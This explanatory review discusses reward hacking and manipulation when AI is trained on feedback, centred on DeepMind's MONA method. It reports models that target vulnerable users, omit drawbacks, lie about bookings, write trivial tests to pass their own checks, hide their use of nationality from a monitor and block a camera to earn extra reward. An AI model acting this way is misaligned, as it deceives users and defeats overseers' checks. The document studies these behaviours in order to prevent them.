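Even complete and timely outcome data can be misleading if it includes the user's satisfaction. An assistant that talks with someone for a year may change what that person wants. Their satisfaction at the end could mean that the advice served their original aims, or that the assistant replaced those aims with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a simple example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one gets a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that gets +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. If Bob instead judges every step at the end,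 the total is positive after a single step, because the converted Bob approves of that step too. Waiting for his final judgment, which is the appeal of hindsight feedback, therefore strengthens the incentive to convert him.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him here, but it would also hold people to views they had good reason to abandon. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought a patient started with. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person, influenced or not, likes at least as much as having no assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant can meet that standard only by doing nothing.

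Changing the waiting time doesn't solve the problem either. Waiting longer to measure outcomes shows that clickbait eventually drives people away, but it also gives slow persuasion and other kinds of multi-step reward hacking time to work.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such incentives do to a language model by training Llama-3-8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the assistant highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. They concede that this setting was unrealistic, since harmful choices don't usually feel so rewarding.

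Their result about targeting is more worrying. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Measuring average satisfaction can't reveal this, because the harmed users are satisfied too. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this case. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data in a flight-booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of travelling.

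That study used only simulated users, because the researchers expected real ones to be costly and raise ethical problems. Companies have since trained on real users' reactions. At Meta, the model trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a dependent user would be easiest to exploit. But the results are broken down by type of conversation, not by type of user, so they don't show whether the model targeted vulnerable users. Together with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, they show that real feedback can push a deployed model towards pleasing people. Nobody seems to have shown that a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable users.

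Personalisation could make targeting easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that adapt to each user, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes.

Researchers can at least measure whether an assistant changes people's beliefs and behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that record participants' beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after they talk to a model, along with their later behavior. A comparison group reads a card with fixed text instead. The difference between the groups shows how much the conversation changed people, but not whether the change was justified. Developers can also give more weight to outcomes that an assistant can't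 inflate by persuading the user, such as a blood pressure reading or a bank balance. Advice about whether to leave a partner has no such measure. Only the user can report how it turned out, and the assistant may have influenced the user's judgment.

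## Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

When developers train a model on later outcomes, they also reward it for influencing whoever or whatever reports those outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes going back to forecasts when training agents that work through a task in many steps. An evaluator, called the overseer, estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Training rewards the action for its immediate result and for this estimate, whatever happens later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because only the overseer's estimate takes later steps into account.

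### Hacks that take one step or several

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking is a single undesired action that gets a high reward, such as a flattering reply. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high reward. For example, an agent might block a sensor and then do something the sensor would have recorded.

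MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking, which its inventors consider harder to detect. A longer plan gives the agent more options, including early steps that make later ones hard to evaluate reliably. It can also lead to situations that nobody has seen before, where the overseer has little besides the score to judge by.

### What the training maximises

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a_t in state s_t that maximises

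r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ · r(s_t+1, a_t+1) + γ² · r(s_t+2, a_t+2) + …]

The expectation covers every later reward in the task, discounted by γ per step. MONA replaces it with the overseer's approval:

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can think for a long time, commission research or ask the agent to explain itself, but can't wait to see how things turn out.

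MONA's approval plays much the same role as V, the evaluator's guess about the future, in Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy discard this guess and let the robot plan. MONA does the opposite, because planning can find strategies that score well for reasons nobody understands.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing those tests.

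| The agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Easy tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares total rewards, so it favours easy tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it compares only the scores for that step, which are 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones, so it favours thorough tests. The overseer only has to rate thorough tests slightly higher and doesn't need to suspect why the model would write easy ones.

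Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts in the objective. Under ordinary training, the agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has one only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. This follows because later rewards aren't in the objective, so the agent can't raise its score by affecting them. The agent still has a reason to manipulate the overseer's opinion of the current step.

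### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model.

In the programming task, the model trained on 649 problems and was evaluated on another 500. The researchers told it that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training. It wrote ten tests for each problem, and a second model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Its program then earned a reward for the share of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

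After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote themselves, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

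In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests too, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner, one of the researchers, thinks the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the reason to write easy tests, but unplanned rewards for thoroughness may explain why the agent wrote good ones.

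In the loan task, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

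The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing wrong with its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, its performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still used nationality without openly mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training had made it less likely to bring up the subject. So a model can hide its reasons even when nobody penalises it for stating them.

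The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Each box earned 1 point, so an agent that blocked the camera first could push in both. To set the approval, the researchers trained a separate agent to push in one box and calculated how many points that agent could expect from each position. Blocking the camera would not help the separate agent, so blocking earned no extra approval.

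*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data the DeepMind team released. The ordinary agent exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never exploited it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

MONA could also remove the behaviour after an agent had learned it. The researchers used MONA to retrain an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to push in one box in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. This shows that MONA does more than make an agent less likely to discover the trick.

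### How good the foresight has to be

The approval in the camera game came from an agent that already knew the right behaviour, which no real overseer could guarantee. The researchers therefore added Gaussian noise to the approval. They also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which training sums real rewards before using the approval instead.

A horizon of one step was enough when approval was accurate. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it learned to block the camera if the horizon was too long. Lindner puts the workable range at roughly 5 to 15 steps.

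An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always get more reward. In an example from the paper, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in turn, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares two-step totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and ends with −91.

Gaussian noise is a random error, and Lindner calls it fairly benign. A systematic forecasting error could do more harm, especially if overseers consistently approve of the first step of a hack. Lindner thinks this is unlikely because such steps usually look odd, but regards it as an open question.

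Filan describes when an overseer would make this mistake. Suppose an agent proposes a company structure that will eventually make large profits through fraud. An overseer who foresees neither the profits nor the fraud has no reason to approve the proposal, and one who foresees both will object. The danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts the profits but not the fraud.

Better forecasting can therefore make MONA less safe. Lindner agrees that a prediction market could fail in this way, because its traders only need to predict the final score. An AI forecaster could fail in the same way if it predicts measured success very well but doesn't explain how that success comes about.

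Heath tested approval from a learned model instead of an expert. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their estimates was the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

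### When approval depends on outcomes

Basing the approval on what actually follows from an action can bring back the multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving the agent's summary to a fixed model, letting that model make the decision and using its score as the approval. Although training still looked only one step ahead, the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to decide by nationality, so the fixed model carried out the second step of the hack.

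They rank six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after the action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
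6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary training.

Methods further down the ranking let the agent use more strategies that the overseer wouldn't have thought of, including harmful ones. The researchers expect that asking the overseer to predict an action's usefulness will often be the right choice. They tested only parts of the ranking.

### What MONA gives up

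MONA does not prevent flattery or any other hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answers to its own tests, and the researchers needed the length penalty to discourage this. They advise developers to make each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Lindner gives the example of reviewing an agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

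MONA also misses good plans that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably not have found it. Filan is less sure, because commentators who saw the move found it strange but not foolish, so a panel of experts might have approved it.

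An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect by taking over afterwards, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Like RLHF, MONA relies on judging being easier than doing, so it works less well when the overseer can't foresee an action's consequences.

MONA also doesn't guarantee safety. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might pursue goals that training didn't reward.

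The DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited and the method can reduce performance. Rohin Shah wrote in comments on *MONA*, a blog post he co-wrote with Farquhar and Lindner, that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. Agents now often cheat on automated tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. This strengthens the case for testing MONA, though a program that hard-codes the expected answers may be a single-step hack, which MONA wouldn't prevent.

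Shah also wrote that the core team had moved on to other work. Lindner most wanted to see a test on a realistic task, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Supervising each step of reasoning

MONA is closely related to process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer. This lets an overseer mark down a bad step even if the solution reaches the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues studied process supervision for mathematics problems in 2022, as did Lightman and colleagues in 2023.

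But rewarding each step doesn't make training short-sighted, because developers usually still maximise the sum of the rewards, so an early step gets credit for any later reward it makes possible. The ordinary agents in DeepMind's programming and loan tasks received step rewards and still learned multi-step hacks. Lindner says that some people originally used "process supervision" for what is now called MONA, but that the term has come to mean step rewards without the short horizon.

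Step rewards are now common in research on agents that do long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes AgentPRM, which scores each step for promise and progress, and SWE-TRACE, which uses written criteria to score steps in software engineering. Some other methods calculate step rewards from final outcomes. MONA excludes such rewards because they credit the agent for an outcome even if no overseer understood how the step led to it.

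### Foresight or hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA because an agent can tamper with outcomes over many steps, whereas Liang and colleagues use hindsight feedback because even a single reply can distort the evaluator's forecast of what will happen.

| | Hindsight feedback works better when | MONA works better when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause of the outcome | The user or the world produces it after the reply | The agent produces it through its own later actions |
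| Tampering | The agent can't change the measurement | The agent can change the measurement |
| Number of steps | There is one | There are many |
| Overseer's foresight | It is poor, or the output can distort it | It is good enough to tell a useful step from an odd one |

Hindsight feedback works better in the 8K television example. An evaluator who learns the television's resolution usually prefers the honest reply, and the assistant can't change the resolution. MONA's overseer believes the false assurance and expects it to be worth 0.8, while the honest reply is worth 0. With no other immediate reward, the overseer's approvals equal these values, so MONA trains the assistant to lie. A shorter horizon can't help, because the conversation has only one step. Lindner points out that RLHF is already close to MONA in this respect, since developers usually train each response separately.

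For a case that favours MONA, suppose an agent runs a landlord's repair service for a month and the evaluator judges it by the recorded complaints. On the first day, the agent can keep the complaints form or replace it with one so long that few tenants will finish it.

| Plan | Approval for the first step | Result on record | True result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the form and do good repairs | 0 | 5 | 5 |
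| Lengthen the form and do poor repairs | −0.2 | 8 | 1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator who sees the records at the end of the month prefers the second plan 95% of the time. MONA's overseer sees no point in a longer form and approves of it slightly less, so training steers the agent away from it. The overseer doesn't have to guess what will happen to the complaints. But if the agent persuades the overseer that the extra questions will help the repair team, MONA rewards the change.

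Hindsight would also work here if the evaluator inspected the flats instead of reading the records. Task length matters partly because a longer task gives the agent more chances to interfere with what the evaluator will look at.

Long tasks don't always favour MONA. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes agents that play the strategy game Freeciv, where the current score often disagreed with the eventual outcome. Ordinary language-model judges had trouble detecting this. The researchers replayed saved positions to see how they turned out, then trained a judge on the results. This judge ranked positions by their future value more reliably, and its scores were especially useful as rewards in the middle of the game. MONA would exclude it because it was trained on outcomes. When the game's rules make the result hard to fake and judges predict outcomes poorly, excluding it gives up a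 useful reward and adds little safety.

### Whether simulated outcomes avoid the objection

Part of MONA's objection to hindsight doesn't apply to simulated outcomes. An agent gains nothing by tampering with a real sensor if its reward comes from a simulation that leaves the sensor out. A simulation also lets people judge a future before it has changed them. Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, could see that an assistant would turn him into a believer and reject that future before his views changed. Lindner makes a similar point about a drug that would make people approve of having taken it.

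The rest of the objection depends on who acts in the simulation. If the agent keeps acting, it has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary training and can learn any multi-step hack the simulator allows. If someone else acts, the agent can still influence what that person does, as it influenced the fixed model in the loan task.

In Liang and colleagues' method, a simulated user acts on the assistant's reply, so the reply can still influence what the user buys. This influence was mostly useful in their shop, where a product that met the user's requirement was a good result. The same kind of influence did harm in the loan task, because the score rewarded decisions based on nationality.

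Simulation therefore protects against tampering with real measurements, but not against a flawed idea of success. Liang and colleagues address a kind of flattery that Farquhar and colleagues classify as a single-step hack. For future systems with superhuman abilities, Farquhar and colleagues would keep foresight feedback and deal with such hacks by helping overseers judge better. The loan experiment supports their warning about outcomes, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same task.
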